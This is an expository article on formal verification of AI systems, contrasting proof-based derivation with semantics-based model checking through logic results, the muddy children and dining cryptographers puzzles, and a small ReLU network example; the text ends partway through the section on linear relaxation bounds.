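# Proof-based and semantics-based formal verification of AI systems

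## What it means to prove a property and what it means for it to be true

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a system behaves as its designers require. A test shows what a system did on the inputs that somebody tried, while a successful verification covers every input and every course of events that a mathematical description allows. Engineers routinely apply formal methods to integrated circuits and software. Researchers now apply them to neural networks, autonomous vehicles and other AI systems, which have far too many possible inputs to test one by one.

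Proof-based verification establishes a property by deriving it in a formal system. The derivation is a chain of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check it step by step. Semantics-based verification establishes a property by showing that it is true in a mathematical model of the AI system, for example by visiting every state the model can reach. In the 1930s and 1940s, logicians worked out much of the relation between proof and truth in a model, and their results still limit what a verifier can do.

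### The question a verifier answers

Verification takes three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a specification, which is a formal statement of the desired property. The verifier reports whether the system satisfies the specification in that environment. It usually supports a "no" with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the specification, and sometimes supports a "yes" with a certificate, data that an independent program can use to confirm the answer.

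Verifying a car with automatic emergency braking requires a model of the system, a model of its environment and a specification. The system consists of the brake controller, the car's mechanics, a camera and a neural network that recognises objects in the images. The environment contains the other road users, and the specification might require a minimum distance from all of them. All three are hard to get right. If the environment model lets other drivers do anything physically possible, some crash is always possible and verification fails however good the brakes are. If the model includes too few of their possible actions, a successful proof gives little assurance about safety on a real street. The specification is easier to write for the whole car than for the network alone, because nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like in an image.

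### A machine with four states

A much smaller system is enough to show both kinds of evidence at work. A robot arm stands behind a guard. The guard is open or shut and the arm is moving or still, which makes four states. The controller has two rules:

- Start: if the arm is still, set it moving.
- Stop: if the arm is moving, bring it to rest.

Neither rule opens or closes the guard, and the environment model assumes that nobody else does either. The machine begins with the guard shut and the arm still. The specification is that the arm never moves while the guard is open.

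The semantics-based check examines each reachable state. From the initial state, only Start applies, and it leads to "shut and moving". From there, only Stop applies, and it leads back to the initial state. The search finds only these two states, and the guard is shut in both, so the specification holds. This is model checking in its simplest form. It requires no ingenuity, and it finds errors as easily as it confirms their absence. If the environment model includes a technician who can open the guard, the search soon returns a counterexample in which the technician opens the guard and the controller then starts the arm.

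The proof-based check uses an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Number the steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write Shut(t) for "the guard is shut at step t". Two axioms describe the relevant part of the machine:

1. Shut(0).
2. For every t, if Shut(t) then Shut(t+1).

The rule of induction turns these into "for every t, Shut(t)". One more step of elementary logic gives "for every t, it is not the case that the arm is moving and the guard is open", which is the specification. Because the derivation never lists the states, the same few lines would work for an arm with infinitely many positions and speeds, provided that no rule opens the guard.

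Somebody has to find the invariant for the proof. The specification itself does not work here, because the induction step must hold for every state that satisfies the proposed invariant, including states the machine can never reach. The state "open and still" is unreachable but satisfies the specification, and Start leads from it to "open and moving", which violates the specification. The induction therefore needs a stronger invariant, "the guard is shut", which excludes "open and still".

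### Derivability and truth in all models

Logicians use two similar symbols for the two notions. The Open Logic Project's *Proofs and semantics*, a chapter of a logic textbook, defines them as follows, with Γ standing for a list of premises:

- Γ ⊢ A means that there is a proof which ends with A and whose only undischarged assumptions are in Γ.
- Γ ⊨ A means that no interpretation makes everything in Γ true and A false.

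An interpretation, or model, specifies a collection of objects and gives each symbol a meaning in terms of those objects. Logicians write M ⊨ A when the statement A is true in the model M.

In this notation, the state search established M ⊨ A, where M is the four-state machine and A the specification. The derivation established Γ ⊢ A, where Γ holds the two axioms and the induction principle. If the rules of proof are reliable, A is true in every model of Γ, including the four-state machine. A machine with a meddling technician violates axiom 2, so it is not a model of Γ, and the derivation does not show whether A is true in it.

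Proofs and models also make different things easy to show. One proof is enough to show that a statement holds in all models, and a proof can be checked line by line. Showing directly that a statement has no proof would require reasoning about all possible proofs. As the Open Logic Project points out, it is usually simpler to construct one interpretation in which the statement is false. This is why people tend to look for a derivation when they expect a statement to hold and for a counterexample when they expect it to fail.

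Papers do not always use ⊢ and ⊨ for different relations. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) uses ⊢ for truth in all models of a theory, which the textbook writes as ⊨. This is harmless there because provability and truth in all models hold in exactly the same cases in the paper's logic, though they do not in stronger logics.

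### Text, behaviour and the evidence for each

The distinction between derivation and model is easy to confuse with the distinction between syntactic and semantic properties. A syntactic property is a property of a program's text, such as "the controller's code contains no command that opens the guard", which a text search can check. A semantic property concerns what the system does, whatever text describes it, such as "the arm never moves while the guard is open". If a programmer adds a command to open the guard in a branch of the code that never runs, the syntactic property no longer holds, but the semantic one still does because the behaviour has not changed.

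A derivation manipulates text but can establish facts about behaviour, so the two distinctions do not coincide. The robot arm's specification, for example, concerns behaviour, and both the derivation and the state search established it. Syntactic properties can also be evidence about behaviour. The absence of any guard-opening command implies axiom 2, provided the environment does not move the guard. Type systems, which accept or reject a program by rules about its text, rely on the same kind of link. Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides a non-trivial semantic property for every program, but it does not rule out a proof about a particular program.

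### Soundness and three senses of completeness

Soundness allows a derivation to count as evidence about behaviour. A proof system or verifier is sound if whatever it certifies is true in the chosen semantics. For a proof system, this means that Γ ⊢ A always implies Γ ⊨ A. Soundness is usually proved by checking that every logical axiom is true in all models and that every rule preserves truth, so that derivations of any length preserve it too. A rule that derived "for every t, Shut(t)" from axiom 2 alone would be unsound, since a machine whose guard starts open and stays open satisfies axiom 2.

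Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier that never certifies anything is sound. Sound methods differ in how much they can certify, and "complete" has three meanings in this context.

| Term | What it requires | An example that has it | An example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proof system | Every statement true in all models has a derivation | The standard rules of first-order logic | Any effective set of rules for second-order logic with full semantics |
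| Complete theory | For every sentence of the language, the axioms prove it or prove its negation | Arithmetic of the natural numbers with addition only | Arithmetic of the natural numbers with addition and multiplication, as axiomatised by Peano |
| Complete verifier | The algorithm certifies every instance in which the property holds | Exhaustive search of finite models | A search that tracks the arm and ignores the guard |

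A search that ignores the guard, as in the last entry, has to allow for both of the guard's positions at every moment. It therefore works with an over-approximation, a set that contains all real behaviours and possibly others. Here the set also includes "open and moving", which never actually happens, so the search cannot certify the robot arm even though the arm is safe. The search is still sound, because it never certifies an unsafe machine.

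The usage of these terms varies too. Isac and colleagues call a verification algorithm sound if its answers are always correct and complete if it terminates on every query. An algorithm that is both sound and complete decides its problem. Together, these requirements are somewhat stronger than those in the table, since an algorithm could certify every safe instance and still run forever on some unsafe ones.

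### Gödel's completeness theorem

First-order logic has the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is", which range over individual objects. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked whether a particular set of axioms and rules for this logic was enough to derive every formula that is correct in every domain. In his doctoral thesis the following year, Kurt Gödel proved that it was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007), the theorem is that every valid first-order expression is provable or, equivalently, that every expression is either satisfiable (true in some interpretation) or refutable (its negation has a proof). Gödel extended the result to countable sets of formulas and to logic with identity. Together with soundness, the extended result makes Γ ⊢ A and Γ ⊨ A equivalent.

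The proof shows why a counterexample must exist whenever a derivation does not. For a formula of the form "for every x there is a y such that ψ(x, y)", where ψ has no quantifiers, the proof builds longer and longer finite pieces: ψ(x₀, x₁), then ψ(x₀, x₁) and ψ(x₁, x₂), and so on. If one piece is unsatisfiable, propositional logic already has a proof of its negation, from which Gödel obtained a refutation of the original formula. If all the pieces are satisfiable, their finite models form an infinite tree in which each node has finitely many branches. Such a tree must contain an infinite path, and the models along that path combine into a single model of the original formula.

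A program can therefore list all derivations, and it will eventually find a proof of any statement that follows from the axioms. If the statement does not follow, the program may search forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm avoids this for first-order logic as a whole.

The compactness theorem, which follows from the completeness theorem, states that an infinite set of first-order formulas has a model if every finite subset of it has one. This holds because a derivation is finite, so any contradiction derived from the set uses only finitely many of its formulas. Compactness limits what first-order logic can express.

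### What first-order logic cannot express

Safety is usually a claim about reachability, namely that no finite sequence of steps leads from an initial state to a bad one. No first-order formula R(x, y) can mean "a finite path leads from x to y". Suppose one did. Take R(a, b) together with the formulas "there is no path of length 0 from a to b", "there is no path of length 1 from a to b", and so on for every finite length. Any finite subset of this list has a model, because the path from a to b can be longer than every length the subset excludes. By compactness, the whole list then has a model too. In that model a finite path leads from a to b, but no path from a to b has any finite length, which is a contradiction.

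This is a practical obstacle for people who verify programs with first-order theorem provers. In *Simulating Reachability Using First-Order Logic*, Lev-Ami, Immerman and colleagues (2009) addressed it for programs that rearrange linked data structures in memory. They added a symbol for "reachable", with axioms that make it behave as much like actual reachability as possible. The most natural axiom is that v is reachable from u exactly if u equals v or u has a successor from which v is reachable. They showed that the right-to-left direction of this axiom is enough to prove every valid claim in which reachability occurs only positively, such as the claim that some path exists. Claims that no path exists, which include safety claims, are harder to prove.

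The robot arm's two safe states, "shut and still" and "shut and moving", lead only to each other. Under the axiom just given, the bad state "open and moving" therefore counts as reachable from one exactly if it counts as reachable from the other. Declaring it reachable from both satisfies the axiom, and so does declaring it reachable from neither. The axiom thus has a model in which the bad state counts as reachable although no path leads there, so it cannot prove that the arm is safe.

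An induction principle removes the unwanted model. In Lev-Ami and colleagues' version, if every starting point has a property P and every step preserves P, then every point reachable from a starting point has P. If P is "the guard is shut", the safety of the arm follows immediately. They also gave the prover simpler principles, such as NoExit, which states that if no single step leaves a region, then no path leaves it. NoExit is equivalent to induction, but their prover succeeded more often when it was given such principles ready-made.

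No algorithm can list a set of axioms that captures reachability completely. The method is sound but incomplete. A failed proof attempt may mean that the property is false, the axioms are too weak, or the prover ran out of time or memory. The method still proved every desired property in the examples tried, including the marking phase of a garbage collector, a program that finds memory no longer in use. Earlier work had reported that ESC/Java, an established checker for Java programs, could not verify the marking phase.

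Likewise, no set of first-order axioms describes only the natural numbers. Peano arithmetic consists of basic axioms for successor, addition and multiplication, and an induction axiom for each formula of the language. If we add a new constant c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on, every finite subset of the resulting axioms has a model, so the whole set has one, and that model contains an element greater than every ordinary number. Such non-standard models matter to verification whenever a proof involves the number of steps a machine takes. A property may hold at every step a machine could take but fail at a non-standard "step" in some model of the axioms, in which case the axioms do not prove it.

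### What second-order logic gains and loses

Second-order logic adds quantifiers over properties of objects and relations between them. This is enough to define reachability. An object y is reachable from x if y belongs to every set that contains x and that no step leaves. Second-order logic can also state induction as one axiom about all properties, whereas first-order logic needs an infinite list of axioms that covers only the properties its formulas can define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) explains that this induction axiom and two simple axioms about successors describe the natural numbers up to isomorphism, meaning that all models of these axioms have the same structure.

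Second-order logic is more expressive, but it has no completeness theorem. Addition and multiplication have second-order definitions, so for every first-order sentence B of arithmetic there is a second-order sentence that amounts to "in any structure like the natural numbers, B", and it is valid exactly if B is true of the natural numbers. If second-order logic had a sound and complete proof system whose proofs a program could check, the program could find out whether B is true by listing proofs until it reached one of the second-order sentence for B or for "not B". It would always reach one, so it could decide every question of arithmetic. Gödel's and Alfred Tarski's results rule this out, so no such proof system exists.

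The argument assumes the full semantics, in which "all properties" means all subsets of the domain. The logician Leon Henkin proposed letting the quantifiers range over a designated collection of subsets instead, which may leave some out. Under Henkin's semantics, a completeness theorem holds again, and non-standard models exist again. The formulas are the same under both semantics, so whether a proof system for them is complete depends on which structures count as models.

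### Incompleteness, and why the real numbers escape it

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns theories, so it does not conflict with the completeness theorem, which concerns the proof system of first-order logic. The exact conditions matter because people often apply the theorem where they fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* sets them out. Let F be a formal system that

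- is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation;
- is axiomatizable, meaning that an algorithm can tell whether a given formula is one of its axioms; and
- contains Robinson arithmetic, a set of seven elementary axioms about successor, addition and multiplication, or can interpret it.

Then there is a sentence in the language of F that F neither proves nor refutes. J. Barkley Rosser gave the theorem this form in 1936. Gödel's 1931 version needed a stronger assumption than consistency for one half of the result. For that half, it is enough that F is 1-consistent, which means that F proves no false statement of the form "there is a number n such that P(n)", where a finite calculation can check P(n) for any given n.

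Gödel's proof codes formulas and derivations as numbers, so that "F proves the formula with code x" becomes a formula of arithmetic. Gödel then constructed a sentence G for which F proves that G is equivalent to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, the proof would be a finite object whose correctness F could confirm, so F would also prove "F proves G" and therefore, by the equivalence, "not G". A consistent F therefore does not prove G. G amounts to the statement that F does not prove it, so G is true of the natural numbers. It is false in some non-standard models of F, so the completeness theorem does not guarantee a proof of it.

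As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, a sentence that one system leaves open is trivially provable in another that adopts it as an axiom, so the theorem does not identify truths that are unprovable in any absolute sense. It does imply that no single system of this kind proves every true safety claim. A controller could, for example, work through all derivations in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and open the guard on a moving arm if it ever finds a derivation of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, this controller is safe, but ZFC cannot prove it safe, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger system can prove the controller safe. Nobody builds such controllers, and verification projects more often fail because the right invariant is hard to find or the computation takes too long.

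The condition about arithmetic matters because some theories that don't meet it are complete and decidable. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of the natural numbers with addition alone is one of them. *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry* (Tarski 1998, a reprint of a 1948 monograph) defines a decision method for a class of sentences as one that settles, in a finite number of steps, whether any given sentence belongs to the class. A theory is decidable if it has such a method. The theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order is also complete and decidable, which is more surprising because the reals contain the natural numbers. However, no first-order formula in this language defines the set of natural numbers within the reals, so Gödel's coding of proofs can't be carried out in the theory.

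Tarski's method eliminates quantifiers. For example, the statement "there is a real x with x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0, which no longer mentions x. Tarski showed how to compute a quantifier-free equivalent of every first-order formula about the reals. If the formula is a sentence, meaning that it has no free variables, the result is a comparison of particular numbers, which can be checked by calculation. Collins's *Quantifier Elimination for Real Closed Fields by Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition* notes that many important and difficult mathematical problems fit into this theory but that Tarski's method takes too much computation to be practical, and it presents a faster method. Such improvements have limits, as the title of Davenport and Heintz's 1988 paper, *Real Quantifier Elimination Is Doubly Exponential*, indicates.

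Many neural networks can be described in Tarski's theory. A common building block is the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The theory can express "y = ReLU(x)" as "x > 0 and y = x, or x ≤ 0 and y = 0". The rest of such a network adds numbers and multiplies them by constants. An algorithm can therefore always determine whether some input in a given region produces a forbidden output.

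Other networks use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, eˣ/(eˣ + 1), which involve the exponential function. Tarski asked whether the theory of the reals with addition and multiplication stays decidable when exponentiation is added, and the question has been open since the 1950s. Isac and colleagues proved that exact verification of networks built from ReLU, sigmoid and two related functions is decidable if and only if this extended theory is. Schanuel's conjecture in number theory, if true, would imply that the theory is decidable. Verification does not depend on the answer if a small error is acceptable. For networks with sigmoid or ReLU units, finding the largest and smallest possible output to within a fixed tolerance is NP-complete, and therefore decidable, though no known algorithm is fast in every case.

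## Agents that know things: theorem proving or model checking

Specifications for AI systems sometimes include requirements about knowledge. A railway's designers may require that a train in a shared tunnel knows that no other train is there, and a payment protocol's designers may require that nobody learns who paid. To verify such requirements, they need to define what it means for a machine to know something.

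The standard definition of knowledge in AI was proof-based. *An Operational Semantics for Knowledge Bases* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1994) describes this approach, in which designers stored an agent's knowledge as a collection of formulas, called a knowledge base, and the agent knew a fact if it was provable from those formulas. *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving: A Manifesto* (Halpern and Vardi, 1991) advocates a semantics-based alternative, in which designers represent the agent's knowledge by a suitable model and check whether formulas are true in it. In the notation of the previous section, the question "Γ ⊢ A?" becomes "M ⊨ A?".

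### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

An agent with incomplete information cannot tell the actual world from certain others. In the model that Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, develop, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every world that the agent considers possible. With K₁A for "agent 1 knows A", the definition is:

(M, s) ⊨ K₁A if and only if (M, t) ⊨ A for every world t that agent 1 considers possible in s.

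For a computer system, the worlds are global states. Each global state lists the local state of every agent, such as the contents of its memory, and an agent considers possible exactly those global states in which its own local state is the same as in the current one. The designer ascribes knowledge in this sense to the agent from outside. The agent does not have to compute anything or answer any question, and Fagin and colleagues find it useful to ascribe knowledge even to wires.

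A fact is common knowledge among a group of agents if everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the model, this means the fact holds in every world reachable from the actual one in any number of steps, where each step leads from a world to one that some agent in the group considers possible there.

### Three muddy children

The muddy children puzzle illustrates the method. Three children all have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees the other two foreheads but not their own. Their father announces, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead," and then asks repeatedly whether any of them knows if their own forehead is muddy. The children are truthful, reason perfectly and answer at the same time.

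A world is a string of three digits, one per child, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean. There are eight worlds, and the actual one is 111. Two worlds look the same to a child if they differ at most in that child's own digit. If we draw a line between each such pair, the worlds form the corners of a cube. Each public statement deletes the worlds in which it would have been false.

| Stage | Worlds deleted | Worlds left | What child 1 considers possible in 111 |
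|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | none | 8 | 111 and 011 |
| After the announcement | 000 | 7 | 111 and 011 |
| After everyone answers "No" once | 100, 010, 001 | 4 | 111 and 011 |
| After everyone answers "No" twice | 110, 101, 011 | 1 | 111 |

The first round of answers deletes 100 because child 1 would have answered "Yes" there. The only other world that child 1 could have confused with 100 is 000, which the announcement has already removed. The second round deletes 110 for the same reason, since 010 has already been removed. When the father asks a third time, one world is left and all three children answer "Yes". A program can do this by evaluating formulas such as K₁p₁ in each remaining world, where p₁ means that child 1 is muddy.

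The announcement matters, although every child could already see two muddy foreheads, because it makes "someone is muddy" common knowledge. In 111, child 1 considers 011 possible. In 011, child 2 considers 001 possible, and in 001, child 3 considers 000 possible. This path ends in a world without mud, so the fact was not common knowledge before the father spoke. Without the announcement, every child would be in doubt in all eight worlds and would answer "No" in each, so the answers would carry no information. The announcement also has to be public, because telling each child privately would not make the fact common knowledge.

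### What a derivation would need

A deductive approach starts with axioms for knowledge. Under the usual axioms, an agent knows only what is true, knows the consequences of what it knows, and knows both what it knows and what it does not know. By a further rule, every agent knows whatever is provable. Common knowledge needs its own axioms and an induction rule: if A implies that everyone knows both A and B, then A implies that B is common knowledge. Here A serves as the invariant, as "the guard is shut" did for the robot arm.

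The next premises describe what each child knows about the others. For each ordered pair of children, one premise states that if the second is muddy, the first knows it, and another states that if the second is clean, the first knows it. With three children there are twelve such premises, and they and the father's announcement are common knowledge. If only child 1 were muddy, child 1 would know that the other two are clean and that someone is muddy, and would therefore answer "Yes". The first "No" excludes this, and likewise for the other children, so it becomes common knowledge that at least two are muddy. If only children 1 and 2 were muddy, child 1 would know that child 3 is clean and that at least two children are muddy, and would answer "Yes" to the second question. The second "No" excludes this and likewise the other pairs, so all three are muddy.

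The formal version is longer for two reasons. First, "Child 1 does not know" is true in the first round and false in the third, so the formulas have to index knowledge by round, and a premise has to state that the children forget nothing. Second, the premises about what the children see do not imply that they will answer "No", because they do not rule out that a child has looked in a mirror, so the derivation has to take both rounds of answers as extra premises. In the model, child 1's doubt needs no premise, because the world 011 represents it.

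*Completeness and Complexity*, the third chapter of *Reasoning About Knowledge*, proves that the axioms are nonetheless sound and complete for formulas with common knowledge, so every valid formula can be proved from them. Common knowledge is a claim about reachable worlds, and no first-order formula can define reachability, but completeness is still possible because the language of the puzzle is propositional. It has no quantifiers over objects and cannot express arithmetic, and every satisfiable formula has a finite model. Validity is therefore also decidable.

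### Comparing the costs

An algorithm can check a formula in a finite model by taking the formula's subformulas from shortest to longest and labeling each world with those that are true there. This takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. According to van der Meyden's lecture notes, *Model Checking and Axiomatization*, this bound still holds when the formula contains common knowledge.

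Deciding whether a formula is true in all models is harder. With two or more agents, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the formula's length. Adding common knowledge makes it EXPTIME-complete. It has been proved that no algorithm solves an EXPTIME-complete problem in polynomial time on all inputs, whereas the corresponding claim about NP-complete problems remains a conjecture.

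These figures favour model checking, but they are based on different inputs. The time model checking takes depends on the size of the model, which can be exponential in the size of the puzzle. With 30 children, the cube has 2³⁰ worlds, more than a billion, but there are only 1,740 premises about sight. A short proof by induction on the number of muddy children solves the puzzle for any number of children. The bound also assumes that a program can quickly look up whether a basic fact holds in a world. *Completeness and Complexity* gives the example of a chess position, where a program cannot quickly determine whether "White can win from here" is true.

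### Adding time

When the manifesto appeared, model checking was already ten years old in another field. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recall in *Model Checking* that two of them in the United States and the third in France developed it independently in 1981 to verify programs that run indefinitely, such as operating systems and communication protocols. Proofs about such programs were tedious to write by hand. The method confused many colleagues at first, because logicians had studied whether a formula is true in some model or in all models and had not found truth in one given model interesting.

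The specifications came from temporal logic. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes a single run of a system with operators such as G ("always"), F ("at some time") and X ("at the next step"). The robot arm's specification is G ¬(moving ∧ open), and a system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do. LTL cannot express some simple requirements, such as "P holds at every even-numbered step". It also cannot express "from every reachable state it is possible to restart", which is about branching futures and can be written in a different logic, CTL. Checking a CTL formula takes time linear in both the model and the formula. For LTL the time is linear in the model and exponential in the formula, which is often tolerable because formulas are short. Clarke and colleagues suggest that expressiveness may matter even more than efficiency, since a method is useless if it cannot express the required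 property.

Combining time with knowledge took longer. *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2015) reports that theorem proving for epistemic logics, the logics of knowledge, attracted little attention as a way to verify actual systems, partly because of its complexity, and that the first work on model checking them dates from 1999. One example in the paper is the dining cryptographers protocol. Three cryptographers learn that either one of them or the US National Security Agency has already paid for their dinner. They want to find out whether the agency paid, without identifying the payer if it was one of them. Each neighbouring pair flips a coin that only those two can see, and each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they can see match. A cryptographer who has paid announces the opposite of the truth.

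Each coin affects two announcements, so the number of "different" announcements is even if everyone is truthful and odd if one person lies. The specification requires that after an odd count, each cryptographer who did not pay knows that one of the others did but does not know which, and that after an even count, it is common knowledge that none of them paid. Both conditions hold in the model. For a cryptographer who did not pay to be unable to tell which colleague did, every run in which one colleague pays must be matched by another run, indistinguishable to that cryptographer, in which the other colleague pays.

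### Properties that compare runs

Privacy is one of many requirements that concern several runs together, which computer scientists call hyperproperties. An ordinary temporal property is true or false of a single run, while a hyperproperty is true or false of a set of runs. For example, a classifier is robust if it gives the same output for any two nearly identical inputs. A lending system treats men and women equally, in one simple sense, if it makes the same decision on any two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

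Three small systems show that LTL cannot express the lending requirement. System A approves a man and a woman with identical files, and system B refuses both. A and B are both fair, so if an LTL formula expressed fairness, it would be true of all their runs. System C approves the man and refuses the woman. Each run of C is also a run of A or B, so the formula would be true of C too, although C is unfair. The argument applies to any logic whose formulas are evaluated on one run at a time. It does not apply when one of the two inputs is fixed in advance, because the output for that input is then a known constant and robustness around that input is a property of single runs.

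HyperLTL extends LTL with quantifiers over runs. The lending requirement begins "for all runs π and π′", and a model checker can test it by running two copies of the system side by side. A model checker can check any HyperLTL formula in a finite model, but each switch between "for all runs" and "there is a run" can add another exponential to the complexity.

Satisfiability, the question of whether a HyperLTL formula is true of any set of runs, is undecidable, although an algorithm can check a formula against a given finite model. A run can encode one configuration of a Turing machine, with one tape cell per step. A formula can then require that some run encodes the starting configuration, that no run encodes a halted one, and that for every run there is another that encodes the next configuration. Some set of runs satisfies this formula exactly when the machine never halts, and no algorithm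 can decide that for all machines.

Having a finite model does not always make model checking possible. Formulas in strategic logics such as alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) describe what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do, for example that two robots have a joint strategy for never colliding. If every agent sees the whole state, such claims are easy to check. Real agents have imperfect information, so their choices can depend only on what they have observed. If they also have perfect recall, meaning they can use everything they have observed so far, no algorithm can check every ATL formula in every finite model.

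Two agents with different observations are enough for this result. The environment can question them separately about successive stages of a Turing machine's computation, and neither learns which stage the other was asked about. One can set up the rules so that the agents can keep their answers consistent forever only if those answers describe a computation that never halts. The agents' memories grow without bound, so there are infinitely many joint strategies to consider even though the system has finitely many states. If strategies may depend only on the current observation, there are finitely many and the problem is decidable.

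### Where the model comes from

One objection to replacing formulas with a model is that somebody has to supply the model. *Multi-Agent Systems*, a university course by Nebel, Lindner and Engesser (2017), illustrates the difficulty with Alfred, a robot assistant that knows only that Mary knows it is sunny. Someone asks Alfred whether Tom knows this too. Tom knows it in one model that fits Alfred's information but not in another. If Alfred stores just one of these models, the robot will give a definite answer without grounds for it. If Alfred instead stores the formula "Mary knows that it is sunny", the robot can find that neither answer follows and reply "maybe". To get the same reply from models, Alfred would have to consider all those that fit, which brings back the harder problem of validity.

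The same concern applies to the muddy children puzzle, because the cube has built-in assumptions. If it were common knowledge that child 1 is blind, child 1 would consider state 100 possible in state 111, and the cube would need more lines.

In the 1994 follow-up to the manifesto, Fagin and colleagues answer part of this objection by modeling a knowledge base operationally, as a multi-agent system. The designer describes how the agents act and what each can observe, and the possible worlds follow from that description. This works well for a protocol or controller with written rules, but less well for Alfred, whose uncertainty about Tom does not come from any known mechanism.

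Another objection is that the agents in these models are logically omniscient, meaning that they know every logical truth and every consequence of what they know. Halpern, Moses and Vardi reply in *Algorithmic Knowledge* that this does no harm in many analyses, because the designer ascribes the knowledge to the agents, who need not compute it. This is a fair defence for the dining cryptographers, because if even a perfect reasoner cannot identify the payer, ordinary diners cannot either. It is weaker for a robot that has to act on what it knows, because the robot may have enough information to settle a question and still not find the answer in time.

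### Too many states, and how the two approaches combine

The main practical obstacle is state explosion. A system of n processes with m states each can have mⁿ global states, so ten processes with ten states each can have ten billion. According to Clarke and colleagues, listing the states one by one may be adequate for about a million. Larger systems need other techniques, such as compact data structures that represent huge sets of states, or merging states that differ only by a swap of identical components. These techniques have extended model checking to many systems with far too many states to list, but the worst case remains exponential unless the complexity classes P and PSPACE are equal, which most researchers believe they are not. Infinite models are a harder limit, because no general procedure checks formulas in them and most cannot be written down.

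Deductive methods, by contrast, can handle infinite-state systems, but they need human guidance and normally give little useful feedback when a property fails, as Uribe notes in *Combinations of Model Checking and Theorem Proving*. They are also relatively complete, meaning that if a safety property holds, a suitable invariant always exists, and a sufficiently powerful prover could verify it. Amir Pnueli, who had introduced temporal logic into program verification, argued in a 1998 talk, *Deductive vs. Model-Theoretic Approaches to Formal Verification*, that the duality between proofs and models matters even more in verification than in classical logic. He reported a feeling in the field that only a combination of the two approaches would cope with large and complex systems.

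Abstraction is the most common way to combine theorem proving and model checking. Suppose the robot arm has a real-valued position and speed, so it has infinitely many states. An engineer replaces both numbers with a single entry, "moving" or "still". The engineer then uses a theorem prover to show, for each rule of the controller, that every step of the real arm corresponds to a step of the simplified one. This takes a few short proofs and no search through states. A model checker can search the simplified four-state machine as before. Because that machine over-approximates the real arm, the result also holds for it.

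The transfer works in only one direction. If the model checker finds a counterexample, the real arm may be unable to follow it, because the simplification may have merged a reachable state with an unreachable one. If so, the engineer has to choose a finer abstraction, such as one that distinguishes slow from fast movement, and repeat both the proofs and the search.

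## A neural network classifier: output bounds and proof certificates

Neural network verifiers simplify much as the engineer did when reducing the robot arm's speeds to "moving" and "still". They enclose everything a network can output in a set that is easy to compute. If this over-approximation is too large to settle the question, they refine it automatically. A few verifiers can also produce a derivation of the result that another program can check, so semantics-based evidence, a proof, or both can support the same verdict.

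### ReLU networks and local robustness

A ReLU network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs using fixed weights, adds a constant and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. A unit is active if the input to its ReLU is positive and inactive if that input is negative. The last layer has no ReLU. In a classifier, it produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

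Even very accurate classifiers can change their answer when someone alters an image too slightly for people to notice. Local robustness excludes this near a given input. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define a network f as robust around an input x̂ if

‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where ε and δ are small constants. For a classifier, the specification usually requires that the same class keeps the highest score throughout the region. Because x̂ is fixed, this is a property of single runs, not a hyperproperty.

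Such a guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of x̂. Ideally, a specification would cover every input the network will receive in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most applications nobody has a precise definition of that set, so specifications use small regions around known examples instead.

Verifiers check the negation of the robustness property, which is that some input in the region produces a forbidden output. If such an input exists, the verifier returns it, and anyone can run the network on it to check it. If none exists, the network is robust in that region.

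### Enclosing the outputs

A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show how the methods work. Let

h = ReLU(x + 0.5), g = ReLU(x − 0.5), y = h − g,

with x between −1 and 1. The specification is y ≤ 1. It holds: y is 0 up to x = −0.5, rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there.

Interval bound propagation computes a range for each value in the network from the ranges of its inputs. The input of h lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so h lies between 0 and 1.5. Similarly, g lies between 0 and 0.5. The difference y is therefore at most 1.5, which is correct but too loose to prove the claim. For y to reach 1.5, h would have to be at its maximum while g was 0, but h reaches its maximum only at x = 1, where g is 0.5. The bound is loose because the method does not account for h and g depending on the same x.

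Linear relaxation keeps some of that information by bounding each unit with straight lines in x. Suppose a ReLU's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. Its output is then at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the line joining the two ends of the graph. The three lines form a triangle around the graph of the function. For h the upper line is h ≤ 0.75(x + 1). Since y subtracts g, an upper bound on y needs lower bounds on g, which are g ≥ 0 and g ≥ x − 0.5. Together these give

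y ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − max(0, x − 0.5).

The right-hand side is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals 1.125. This is closer but still not enough.

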